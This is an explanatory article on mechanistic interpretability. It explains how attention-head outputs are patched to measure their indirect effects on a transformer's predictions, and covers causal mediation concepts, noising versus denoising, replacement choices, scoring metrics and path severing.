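# Attention-head outputs as information carriers in transformers: measuring their indirect effect on predictions

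## Attention-head outputs and indirect effects: the basic ideas

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models. It processes text in a series of layers, then scores every word or word fragment that might come next. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier places in the text to later ones. Each head outputs a vector, or list of numbers. Researchers can overwrite this vector while the model runs and measure how the prediction changes. Under suitable conditions, the size of that change is the head's *indirect effect*, a term from the statistics of cause and effect. These measurements are part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain a model's behaviour through the roles of its internal parts.

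### The residual stream

The text enters the model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, the embedding. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the *residual stream*, and each layer changes that vector only by adding to it. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, slightly adapted, the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

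$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a_i^{(l)}$ is the layer's attention output and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts these scores into probabilities. The larger version of GPT-2, one of the two models Geva and colleagues analyzed, has 48 layers, so its final vector is the sum of the embedding and 96 attention and MLP outputs.

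*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Components read from it through a linear map and write to it by addition, and a layer's output stays there unless a later layer removes it. A vector that a head adds in layer 5 may therefore have no effect until a component in layer 20 reads it.

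Real models also rescale the vector each time a component reads it, a step called layer normalisation. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that we can treat this step as a fixed linear map plus a constant only if we hold the scale factor constant. The formula for a head below still holds if $x$ is the state after rescaling.

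### What one head writes

Suppose a head is working at position $i$. For every position $j$ up to and including $i$, it multiplies the state $x_j$ by a value matrix $W_V$, which gives a short vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. It adds up these value vectors, each scaled by an attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$; the weights lie between zero and one and sum to one. Then it multiplies the total by an output matrix $W_O$, which brings the result back to the full width of the residual stream. All of this is linear in the source states once the weights are in place, so the three steps collapse into one line:

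$$o_i^{(h)} = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{(h)} \, x_j W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

This vector is the *head output*. Textbooks usually present the computation differently: they string the short vectors of all heads together and multiply the result by one large output matrix. Cutting that matrix into one block per head gives the same numbers, and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) uses exactly this cut to express each head's output in the space of the residual stream. The attention output of the layer is then a double sum over heads and source positions:

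$$a_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{(h)} \, x_j W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

Each term belongs to one head and one source token. In a layer with 12 heads, the attention output at the last token of a ten-token prompt is a sum of 120 vectors, and a researcher can inspect or replace any of them.

In this split, the "source token" marks the position a vector came from last, which may not be where the information first appeared. The state $x_j$ in layer 20 contains more than the word at position $j$, because earlier heads have moved information into it and earlier MLPs have added to it.

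The formula also separates two questions that are easy to run together. Where a head reads depends on the attention weights, which come from a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$:

$$\alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{x_i W_Q \,(X_{\le i} W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The matrix $X_{\le i}$ stacks the states of all positions up to $i$, and $d$ is the length of the short vectors. What the head copies from those positions depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$, neither of which appears here. Elhage and colleagues call the part that sets the attention weights the QK (query-key) circuit and the part that determines what is copied the OV (output-value) circuit. Two heads with identical attention weights could write quite different vectors, and one could raise a name's score while the other lowers it. The QK circuit is easier to inspect because the attention weights can be plotted as a grid. *Legible-by-Construction*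 (2026) calls the OV circuit the opaque one, because the coordinates of a value vector need not correspond to anything a person could name.

### Why entities and attributes have to pass through attention

Geva and colleagues use the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", whose correct continuation is "Apple". The model computes its prediction from the vector at the last token, "by". The embedding of "by" contains nothing about a music company, and the MLPs at that position take only that position's vector as input. Geva and colleagues stress that attention is the only module that communicates between positions, and in models of this type it carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. Any information at "by" that distinguishes this company from another must therefore have come through the output of an attention head.

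The simplest case is a transformer with no layers, which Elhage and colleagues consider as a warm-up. It can predict the next token only from the current one, so at best it learns which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often comes after "Barack".

So some attention output on the path from the subject to the prediction must carry useful information, but the argument doesn't establish which route the information takes or what each head contributes. The information may move directly from "Music" to "by", or it may move first to "owned" and then to "by". The head may provide the company's identity and leave a later MLP to supply the owner, or it may provide the owner's name ready for output. Several heads may each contribute a part.

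Testing heads rather than larger components also has practical advantages. Replacing the residual stream at every position of a layer with its values from another prompt simply makes the model give the other prompt's prediction, so the experiment is uninformative. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes this point about whole layers and adds that heads are few enough to test one by one; GPT-2 small has 144. It also notes that a head's output has many dimensions and that a head usually serves more than one function, so finding that a head's output matters does not reveal what it contains.

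### A large attention weight is not a large effect

Each source token contributes its attention weight times its transformed vector, so a token with a large weight contributes little if its vector is close to zero. For example, a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 1. A large weight is therefore an unreliable sign of importance, though many studies have treated it as one because attention weights are so easy to plot.

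*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) used this to explain an odd finding about BERT, an earlier transformer that fills in missing words. The marker that separates two sentences tends to get very large attention weights, yet changing those weights doesn't change BERT's predictions. Current models do something similar with the first token of the text, which is called an attention sink. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that in five open-weight models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families, the first token's value vector is a third to a tenth as long as a typical one in the same head.

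Length is not the whole story either, since vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, put weight, length and direction into one number. Writing $\tilde v_j$ for the transformed vector $x_j W_V W_O$, they define the contribution of token $j$ to the output $o_i$ as

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \, \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \, \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

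These contributions sum to one, but unlike attention weights they can be negative. To test the measure, Cunningham and Cirone ranked tokens by it and by several alternatives in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then set the transformed vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. Raw attention weights gave the least accurate rankings. Multiplying them by the length of the vector improved the rankings, and taking direction into account improved them further. These results apply only to ordinary tokens, because the comparison left out the sinks, whose removal would have dominated the results. Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks counteract the other tokens and so damp the output, whereas the usual view is that they harmlessly absorb spare attention.

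No fixed discount for attention sinks works everywhere, because their contribution to the output varies between models and layers. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studied models that process both images and text. In model families where every layer can attend to the whole input, visual sinks took 29 to 77 per cent of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the length of the output vector. In the Gemma-4 layers that attend only within a limited window, the sinks had value vectors of ordinary size, and removing the sinks markedly changed the output's direction.

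To find out how a head's output affects the prediction, one has to change that output and run the rest of the model. Knowing exactly what went into the output is not enough, because later layers may not use the direction in which the vector points, or may cancel it. The vector may also raise the scores of the right answer and its nearest competitor by the same amount, which doesn't change which of them ranks higher.

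### Total, direct and indirect effects

The standard vocabulary for such experiments comes from causal mediation analysis. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that has headache as a side effect. Patients with a headache tend to take aspirin, which may affect the disease or alter how well the drug works. The drug can therefore affect a patient's recovery both directly and through the aspirin. Aspirin intake is the *mediator*, a variable through which the cause affects the outcome.

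Let $x$ stand for taking the drug and $x^*$ for not taking it, and let $Y$ be recovery. Write $Z_x$ for the amount of aspirin a patient would take on the drug, and $Z_{x^*}$ for the amount the same patient would take without it. With $E$ for the average over patients, the three effects are

$$\mathrm{TE} = E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$
$$\mathrm{NDE} = E[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$
$$\mathrm{NIE} = E[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

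The *total effect* is the difference the drug makes when patients' aspirin use is free to change in response to it. The *natural direct effect* is the difference the drug makes when patients take only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The *natural indirect effect* is the difference that results when patients go without the drug but take the aspirin it would have led them to take. "Natural" means that each patient's own behaviour sets the aspirin level, rather than a doctor prescribing the same dose for everyone.

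Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but not always in others. In one of his cases, a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The drug cures this patient, so the total effect is large. The direct effect is zero, because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too. The total effect of going from $x^*$ to $x$ always equals the indirect effect of that change minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from $x$ to $x^*$.

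The indirect effect is also very hard to measure in people. It requires giving an untreated patient the amount of aspirin that the same patient would have taken under treatment. The only way to learn that amount is to treat the patient, who then no longer counts as untreated. Randomising patients into two groups does not help, because each patient belongs to only one group. Pearl gives conditions under which the indirect effect can still be estimated, but they rest on assumptions about the causes involved.

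### The same experiment on a network

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this scheme to language models and pointed out that the obstacle disappears there. A network gives the same result each time it processes the same prompt, and an experimenter can set any internal value, so the experimenter can carry out every hypothetical run in the formulas.

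Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1 per cent and "she" about 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They expressed effects as proportional changes, so the total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man" was 13.1 divided by 0.14, minus one, or about 92.6. To measure a single neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the value it takes for "man", and computed the ratio again.

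They also studied attention heads, using a different set of sentences, and found that intervening on ten heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144. However, they changed only the heads' attention weights, which alters how much each head attends to each position but leaves the value vectors as they were. Replacing a head's output is a broader intervention because the new output depends on both the attention weights and the value vectors from the other prompt.

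For head outputs and factual prompts, the correspondence with the drug trial looks like this:

| | Drug trial | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | taking the drug | changing "Eiffel Tower" to "Space Needle" in "The … is located in" |
| Mediator | aspirin intake | the vector one head adds at one position |
| Outcome | recovery | the score of "Seattle" as the next token |
| Unit | one patient | one pair of prompts |

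Four runs of the model are enough to measure the total, indirect and direct effects. In an invented example, the first run uses the Eiffel Tower prompt and gives "Seattle" a score of 2. The second uses the Space Needle prompt and gives "Seattle" a score of 10, so the total effect is 10 − 2 = 8. The third run uses the Eiffel Tower prompt again, but with the head output replaced by the one from the Space Needle run, and the later layers compute as usual. If "Seattle" now scores 5, the indirect effect of this head output is 5 − 2 = 3. The fourth run uses the Space Needle prompt with the head output from the Eiffel Tower run. If "Seattle" scores 8, the direct effect is 8 − 2 = 6. The indirect and direct effects add up to 9, which is more than the total effect of 8. This kind of mismatch occurs in real models, where the effect of one head can depend on the outputs of other heads.

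In symbols, with $M$ for the head output, the indirect effect for one pair of prompts is

$$\mathrm{IE} = Y(x^*, M(x)) - Y(x^*)$$

and its mean over many pairs is the *average indirect effect*. The result depends on which second prompt supplies the replacement and on which score one takes as $Y$.

In mediation analysis, a head's *indirect* effect is the part of the prompt's effect on the prediction that passes through that head. It includes the head's push straight towards the right answer, which would be called direct in everyday language, as well as any effect the head's changed output has through later layers. The direct effect covers all other routes from prompt to prediction. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) note in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that a transformer always has such routes, because the residual stream bypasses every head and the other heads in the layer run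 in parallel.

Terminology and sign conventions also vary between papers. Pearl's definition keeps everything except the mediator at the reference value $x^*$, as in the formula above. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call that quantity the *pure* indirect effect and reserve "natural indirect effect" for the version in which the rest of the model runs on $x$. The general formula in the survey by Mueller and colleagues subtracts the score after the intervention from the score before it, so a replacement that raises the score produces a negative value.

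## Replacing an attention output and scoring the change

Researchers call this experiment *activation patching*. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for it and its variants, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. The measured effect depends on what the experimenter overwrites, where the new values come from, and how the experimenter scores the prediction.

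### One measurement from start to finish

The measurement needs a clean prompt, which the model completes correctly, and a corrupted prompt, which lacks or changes the decisive information. Take "The Space Needle is located in" as the clean prompt and "The Eiffel Tower is located in" as the corrupted one. The steps are:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, save every head output, and record the score.
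2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the score.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen head, overwrite its output with the vector saved in step 1. Later layers then compute as usual from the altered residual stream.
4. Subtract the score in step 2 from the score in step 3.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other heads, do the same for many prompt pairs, and average each head's results.

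In a constructed example, the score is the logit difference, the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Paris". It is 4.0 in the clean run and −2.0 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 6.0. Restoring one head's clean output in the corrupted run gives a score of −0.5. The head's indirect effect is therefore −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5, or 25 per cent of the total effect. The logit of "Paris" is still 0.5 higher than that of "Seattle", so an experimenter who looked only at the top answer would miss the head's effect.

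For $N$ prompt pairs, with $x_k$ the clean prompt of pair $k$, $x_k^*$ the corrupted one and $M$ the head output, the average indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{AIE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big[\,Y(x_k^*,\, M(x_k)) - Y(x_k^*)\,\Big]$$

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) computed this average over 1,000 factual statements, using the probability of the correct answer as $Y$. They first had GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, continue each text, and kept the text only if the correct answer appeared before any other capitalised word. Without this filter, the sample would include facts the model fails to recall, which leave no correct recall to trace.

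The difference between the two prompts determines what the experiment measures. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing activations in "The Colosseum is in". Using activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which components process the landmark, while using those from an Italian translation shows which components register the language. If the two prompts end in "in the city of" and "in the country of", the experiment locates the components that select which attribute to recall. A head whose output is the same for both prompts has no measurable effect, however important it is to the prediction. The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

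### Denoising and noising

The procedure above puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, which is *denoising*. The experimenter can also put a corrupted activation into a clean run, which is *noising*. In the same notation, for a single prompt pair, the two effects are

$$\mathrm{IE}_{\text{denoise}} = Y(x^*, M(x)) - Y(x^*)$$
$$\mathrm{IE}_{\text{noise}} = Y(x) - Y(x, M(x^*))$$

Both effects are positive when the head supports the right answer. Denoising tests whether the head's clean output is sufficient to restore some of the model's performance, and noising tests whether that output is necessary to maintain it. In the constructed example, suppose the corrupted head output lowers the clean run's score from 4.0 to 3.1. The noising effect is then 0.9, or 15 per cent of the total, against 25 per cent for denoising. Both figures are valid. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the two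 operations estimate different causal quantities, because the rest of the model is in a different state in each.

A restored head output also reflects what earlier layers computed. If the head is in layer 30, its saved vector comes from a run in which layers 1 to 29 processed the clean prompt. A large denoising effect therefore shows that the head's output contained useful information, but an earlier MLP may have retrieved it.

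To search for relevant components, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend changing one small thing between the prompts and patching components one at a time. To confirm that a proposed set of components is complete, they recommend varying everything the set is supposed to handle, putting corrupted values into every component outside the set at once, and checking whether the behaviour remains.

### Which part of attention to replace

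| What the experimenter replaces | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|
| One head's attention weights | whether the copied content also matters |
| A layer's whole attention output at one position | which head is responsible |
| One head's output at all positions | where in the text the head acts |
| One head's output at one position | which source tokens supplied the information |

In the gender-bias study that began this line of work on language models, Vig and colleagues replaced only the attention weights. They used sentences from Winobias, a dataset for testing gender bias in pronoun interpretation. One prompt was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies that "she" is the farmer. Vig and colleagues made a second prompt by changing "she" to "he", then ran the original prompt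 with one head's attention weights taken from the "he" version. The score was the probability of "was screaming" divided by the probability of "was caring".

The effects were concentrated in the middle layers of GPT-2, and a model with random weights did not show this pattern. Vig and colleagues repeatedly added the head that most increased the joint effect, and found ten heads that together match the effect of all 144 in GPT-2 small. The first six heads they added were in layers 4 and 5.

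Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the match should be read cautiously: a set selected for its positive contributions could reach the full total by leaving those heads out. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an unsolved problem for circuit analysis in general, since an incomplete set of helpful components can look like a complete explanation. Vig and colleagues also filtered their sample, dropping sentences with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest, which left 87 of 160 sentences for GPT-2 small.

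Patching weights leaves the value vectors unchanged, and the formula for a head output shows what this omits. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ and $x_j$ be the attention weights and source states in the current run, and let primes mark their values on the other prompt. Replacing the whole head output changes it by

$$\underbrace{\sum_j (\alpha'_{ij} - \alpha_{ij})\, x_j W_V W_O}_{\text{change in where the head reads}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j \alpha'_{ij}\, (x'_j - x_j)\, W_V W_O}_{\text{change in what it finds there}}$$

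Replacing the weights alone produces only the first sum. Omitting the second makes little difference for the Winobias sentences, because the two versions are identical up to the final pronoun. In GPT-2, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the states before the pronoun are the same in both runs and the second sum contains only the pronoun's own term.

On factual prompts, patching only a head's attention weights can miss its entire effect. Suppose a head at the last token puts a weight of 0.6 on the end of the landmark's name, whether that name is "Space Needle" or "Eiffel Tower". If its other weights also match, patching the weights leaves the head's output unchanged, even if the head carries the landmark's identity to the prediction. Studies of how heads move information about entities and attributes therefore need to patch outputs.

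Researchers often replace a head's vector just before it is multiplied by the output matrix $W_O$. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) does this for single heads at single positions. The result is the same as replacing the head output itself, because $W_O$ is fixed and maps the shorter replacement vector to the corresponding head output. In many current models, several heads share one value matrix, so replacing the value vectors instead would affect all of them.

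The same study uses two controls. In one, the replacement comes from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different words, which shows how much of the effect doesn't depend on the particular words. In the other, the experimenters patch an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the candidate set. They attribute an effect to the candidate heads only if the matched replacement restores more of the answer than either control. Controls are needed because overwriting almost any vector changes the output somewhat.

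### What to put in its place

The simplest replacement is a vector of zeros. This removes the head's entire output, including any part that is the same on every prompt. If later layers depend on that constant part, removing it damages the prediction even though it carries no information about the landmark. Replacing the output with its average over a dataset keeps the constant part and removes only what is specific to the prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zeros, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.

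Denoising can also use an average as the clean value. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) does this for tasks the model must infer from examples. A clean prompt might pair "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", then ask for the partner of "clean". The corrupted version replaces the first word of each example, pairing "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", so the examples no longer show a consistent relation. The mean of each head's output over many clean prompts then replaces its output on the corrupted prompt. Averaging tends to cancel what is specific to individual prompts and keep what they share, so the test favours heads that carry the task over heads that carry a particular word.

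Meng and colleagues corrupted the input instead. They added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings, then restored clean activations during the noisy run. They repeated this with ten noise samples per prompt. The noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to about 8.5 per cent. This method needs no second prompt, so it works for any subject, but it is sensitive to the amount of noise. When they used a third of that standard deviation, the total effect was too small for them to distinguish the indirect effects.

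The remaining option is to take the replacement output from a matched prompt with another subject of the same kind. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Both prompts concern a political leader and should be completed with a country, so components that handle only those aspects behave alike in the two runs and don't contribute to the measured difference. Replacing the output with zeros or an average gives no such control over which information changes.

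Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested whether using noise or matched prompts changes the conclusions. For factual recall, they built 145 pairs of prompts and restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 at the last subject token. The peak was hardly visible with matched prompts, and across window sizes it was one-fifth to one-half as high as with noise.

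Zhang and Nanda also patched single attention heads in GPT-2 small on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary" and earlier work had already identified the heads involved. They corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by using a matched prompt with "Mary" in its place, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Scored by probability, matched prompts detected one of the three name mover heads, which attend to a name and raise its score, while noise detected none. Noise did detect one of two heads that respond to repeated names, where matched prompts missed both, but neither method came close to detecting all the known heads.

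The attention weights may explain the disagreement. On clean prompts, the name movers gave "Mary" an average weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, the heads kept the same pattern with the roles reversed. Under noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21, so the noise disrupted how they select a name as well as removing information. In a further test that supports this reading, restoring a group of earlier heads that steer the name movers brought back the whole logit difference after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise.

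Zhang and Nanda recommend matched prompts wherever suitable ones exist, but they do not conclude that results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, matched prompts gave a sharper peak than noise did.

Even with matched prompts, the result depends on which word changes. When Zhang and Nanda changed the first "John" and "Mary" to random names, they found all three name movers with almost every variant of the method. They had missed most of these heads when they changed only the second "John". The first corruption changes which names are available to copy, while the second changes which of them is correct, so the two experiments trace different information. Results from a single corruption are therefore weak evidence that a head plays no part in a task.

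### States that no prompt produces

A matched prompt supplies a head output that the model computes on ordinary text. But after the patch, one head's output comes from the Space Needle prompt while the other heads in its layer still have their outputs from the Eiffel Tower prompt, and perhaps no sentence would produce that combination.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* how mixing natural states can create an unnatural one. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius $r$ centred at the origin, and two of them are $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. Their general proof covers every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates, in which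 all combinations of values occur naturally. Patching a single attention head mixes states in the same way, because the outputs of a layer's heads, placed end to end, form one long vector, and the patch replaces a block of its coordinates.

A patched output that falls outside its natural range is often harmless, for example when the difference lies in a direction that later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues call the harmful cases "pernicious", where the patch activates a pathway that the model does not use on real inputs but that happens to produce the expected answer.

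Grant and colleagues construct a small network to show how this could happen. It has three hidden units and predicts class A when the sum of their outputs is positive. Real class A inputs activate the first or second unit but never the third. The researchers then take a class B input and add the average difference between the classes, a common way to test whether a direction represents the class. The network now outputs A, as expected. But in one of the two class B cases, the positive score comes entirely from the third unit, so the result doesn't show how the network recognises real class A inputs.

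In a real model, nobody can normally check whether an intervention succeeded through the correct mechanism, because that mechanism is unknown. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in four models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so Liu and Chen could switch them off after an intervention and see whether its success had depended on them. On one of the two tasks, two measures of how far a patched state lies from natural states did worse than chance at detecting such successes in every model. Successes through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural states than genuine successes did.

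Liu and Chen found that in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on later neurons working outside their usual range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of successes on one task did. Those came from a search procedure that had to optimise the intervention without using the genuine direction. These results are reassuring for ordinary patching, but Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream, not on head outputs, and their check is unreliable when every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is unnatural.

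### How to score the prediction

Let $r$ be the right answer and $r'$ a chosen wrong one, and let the subscripts cl, $*$ and pt stand for the clean, corrupted and patched runs. The three scores in most common use are

$$\Delta P = P_{\text{pt}}(r) - P_*(r)$$
$$\Delta \mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{LD}_{\text{pt}} - \mathrm{LD}_*, \qquad \mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(r) - \mathrm{logit}(r')$$
$$\text{normalised effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{pt}} - \mathrm{LD}_*}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{cl}} - \mathrm{LD}_*}$$

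Probability is the easiest metric to interpret, but when a head shifts the logit difference by a given amount, the resulting change in probability depends on the starting probability. The table shows this for an increase of 1.5 in the logit difference, assuming for simplicity that "Seattle" and "Paris" are the only possible outputs.

| Logit difference | Probability of "Seattle" | Change in probability |
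|---|---|---|
| −6.0 to −4.5 | 0.2% to 1.1% | 0.9 points |
| −2.0 to −0.5 | 12% to 38% | 26 points |
| 2.5 to 4.0 | 92% to 98% | 6 points |

Heads add vectors to the residual stream, and the logits are a linear function of its final state, apart from layer normalisation. A head can therefore easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, but not to a probability. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference partly for this reason. The logit difference is also unaffected by heads that raise both answers' logits equally, such as a head that makes every city name more likely.

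The choice between probability and logit difference matters most for heads that make the right answer less likely. GPT-2 small has two such heads in the John and Mary task, called negative name movers. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by swapping a name, the average probability of "Mary" was 0.03. Restoring a negative head could therefore lower it by at most 0.03, and their threshold for detection was a fall of 0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so it went undetected. When they replaced all the names, the starting probability was 0.0005, and they could detect neither head using probability. They detected both using the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

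The choice of metric can also change where an effect appears to be. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments on factual recall with matched prompts, the summed MLP effects at the last subject token were 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens when scored by probability, but only 1.22 times when scored by logit difference.

The logit difference also has a weakness, because it rises even if a patch only damages the model. In the constructed example, the corrupted run favours "Paris" by 2.0. A patch that erased all information about both cities would bring the difference to zero. That gain of 2.0 is 33 per cent of the total effect, more than the 25 per cent from the head that carried real information. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two logits separately, which would show that the "Paris" logit had fallen and the "Seattle" logit had not risen.

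Normalising puts results from different prompts and models on one scale. Zero means the patch restored nothing, and one means it fully restored the clean score. A negative value means the patch moved the score further from the clean score, and a value above one means it moved the score past it. The ratio works for any numerical output. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) uses it on a transformer that predicts a number rather than a word. The ratio becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs score almost the same. If the total effect for one pair is 0.1, a stray change of 0.2 counts as 200 per cent and can dominate the average. Dividing the average indirect effect by the average total effect avoids this problem.

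Two other scores are Kullback-Leibler divergence and accuracy. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much the model's full set of next-token probabilities differs from the clean run's. In Zhang and Nanda's test, it identified both negative heads, but it also responds to changes unrelated to the task. Accuracy counts only changes of the top answer. It suits a final check on a proposed set of heads, but it works poorly when many heads each contribute a little, because it credits only the head that happens to change the top answer.

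### Patching several layers at once

Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single layer's attention output, or a single MLP output, generally had a negligible effect. They took this to mean that the decisive information builds up over many layers. In GPT-2 XL, one layer's attention output is one of 96 vectors added to a position's residual stream. When an experimenter restores it, the neighbouring layers keep adding outputs computed from the corrupted prompt.

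They therefore restored ten layers together. For a window centred on layer $l$, they set the attention outputs at one position to their clean values in layers $l-4$ to $l+5$. The effects they published for attention and MLP outputs are for windows of this kind. Restoring attention outputs this way at the last token raised the average probability of the right answer from about 8.5 to as much as 16.5 per cent.

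A window makes the result harder to interpret. A single important layer raises the score of every window that contains it, so a narrow effect can appear as a plateau up to ten layers wide. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads per layer, so a full ten-layer window replaces 250 head outputs at once and does not show which of them mattered. The peak may also be higher than the individual layers would suggest. Zhang and Nanda compared windows of MLP outputs with the sum of the separate effects of the same layers. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum.

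Two things could explain why restoring a window of layers has a larger effect than restoring each layer separately. The layers may complete a step together that none can complete alone, or restoring the window may prevent corrupted information from re-entering through the layers between the restored ones, which patching one layer cannot do. In either case, the extra effect belongs to the group, and dividing it among the layers would be arbitrary.

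The gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects varies greatly with the component. When Vig and colleagues patched the attention weights of all heads together, the joint effect differed from the sum by at most 11.3 per cent. For individual neurons in GPT-2 small, on a different set of prompts, the separate effects added up to 4.0 and the joint effect was 112.3. Zhang and Nanda advise starting with single layers and using windows of several layers only when the single-layer effects are too small to read.

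## Restricting the measurement to chosen paths

A head's indirect effect combines the effects of every path from that head to the prediction. When an experimenter overwrites a head's output in layer 5, the change enters the residual stream, where every later component can read it. It may directly increase an answer's logit, change where a head in layer 8 attends, or alter the output of an MLP in layer 6, which later heads then read. A single value for the indirect effect doesn't separate these paths.

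Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, show how quickly the routes multiply. A network with two components $f_0$ and $f_1$, each adding its output to the running vector, computes

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ occurs four times, once for each path: through both components, through either one alone, and through neither. Each additional component doubles the number of paths. A 12-layer transformer has 24 attention and MLP blocks in sequence, so there are more than 16 million paths at a single position, even without splitting the attention blocks into heads. Several interventions isolate some of these paths by holding other parts of the model fixed.

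### Severing

Severing blocks the routes that pass through one kind of module at one position. Meng and colleagues restored the clean residual stream at a token of the subject while the rest of the run used the corrupted subject. They then repeated the run with the later MLP outputs at that token held at their corrupted values, so that the restored state could not act through those MLPs. With $h$ for the restored state and $m$ for the later MLP outputs at its position, the two effects are

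$$\mathrm{IE} = Y(x^*, h(x)) - Y(x^*)$$
$$\mathrm{IE}_{\text{severed}} = Y(x^*, h(x), m(x^*)) - Y(x^*)$$

Suppose restoring the state normally raises the probability of "Seattle" by 8 percentage points, but by only 2 with the MLPs severed. The 6-point gap means most of the state's effect depends on how those MLPs respond to it. If the effect were still 8 points with the MLPs severed, the state could act without them, for example because later positions attend to it. The gap is only a rough measure of what passes through the MLPs, because the severed modules still produce outputs computed from the corrupted subject, and these may counteract the restored state.

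In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found such a gap for MLPs when they restored states in the lowest layers, but no similar pattern when they severed attention. The absence of a gap for attention is weak evidence about whether attention carries the subject's information to the prediction. Severing attention at the subject token fixes only what attention writes there, so heads at later positions can still read from the token. The attention outputs at the subject token can also add little, because restoring one state leaves the earlier subject tokens corrupted.

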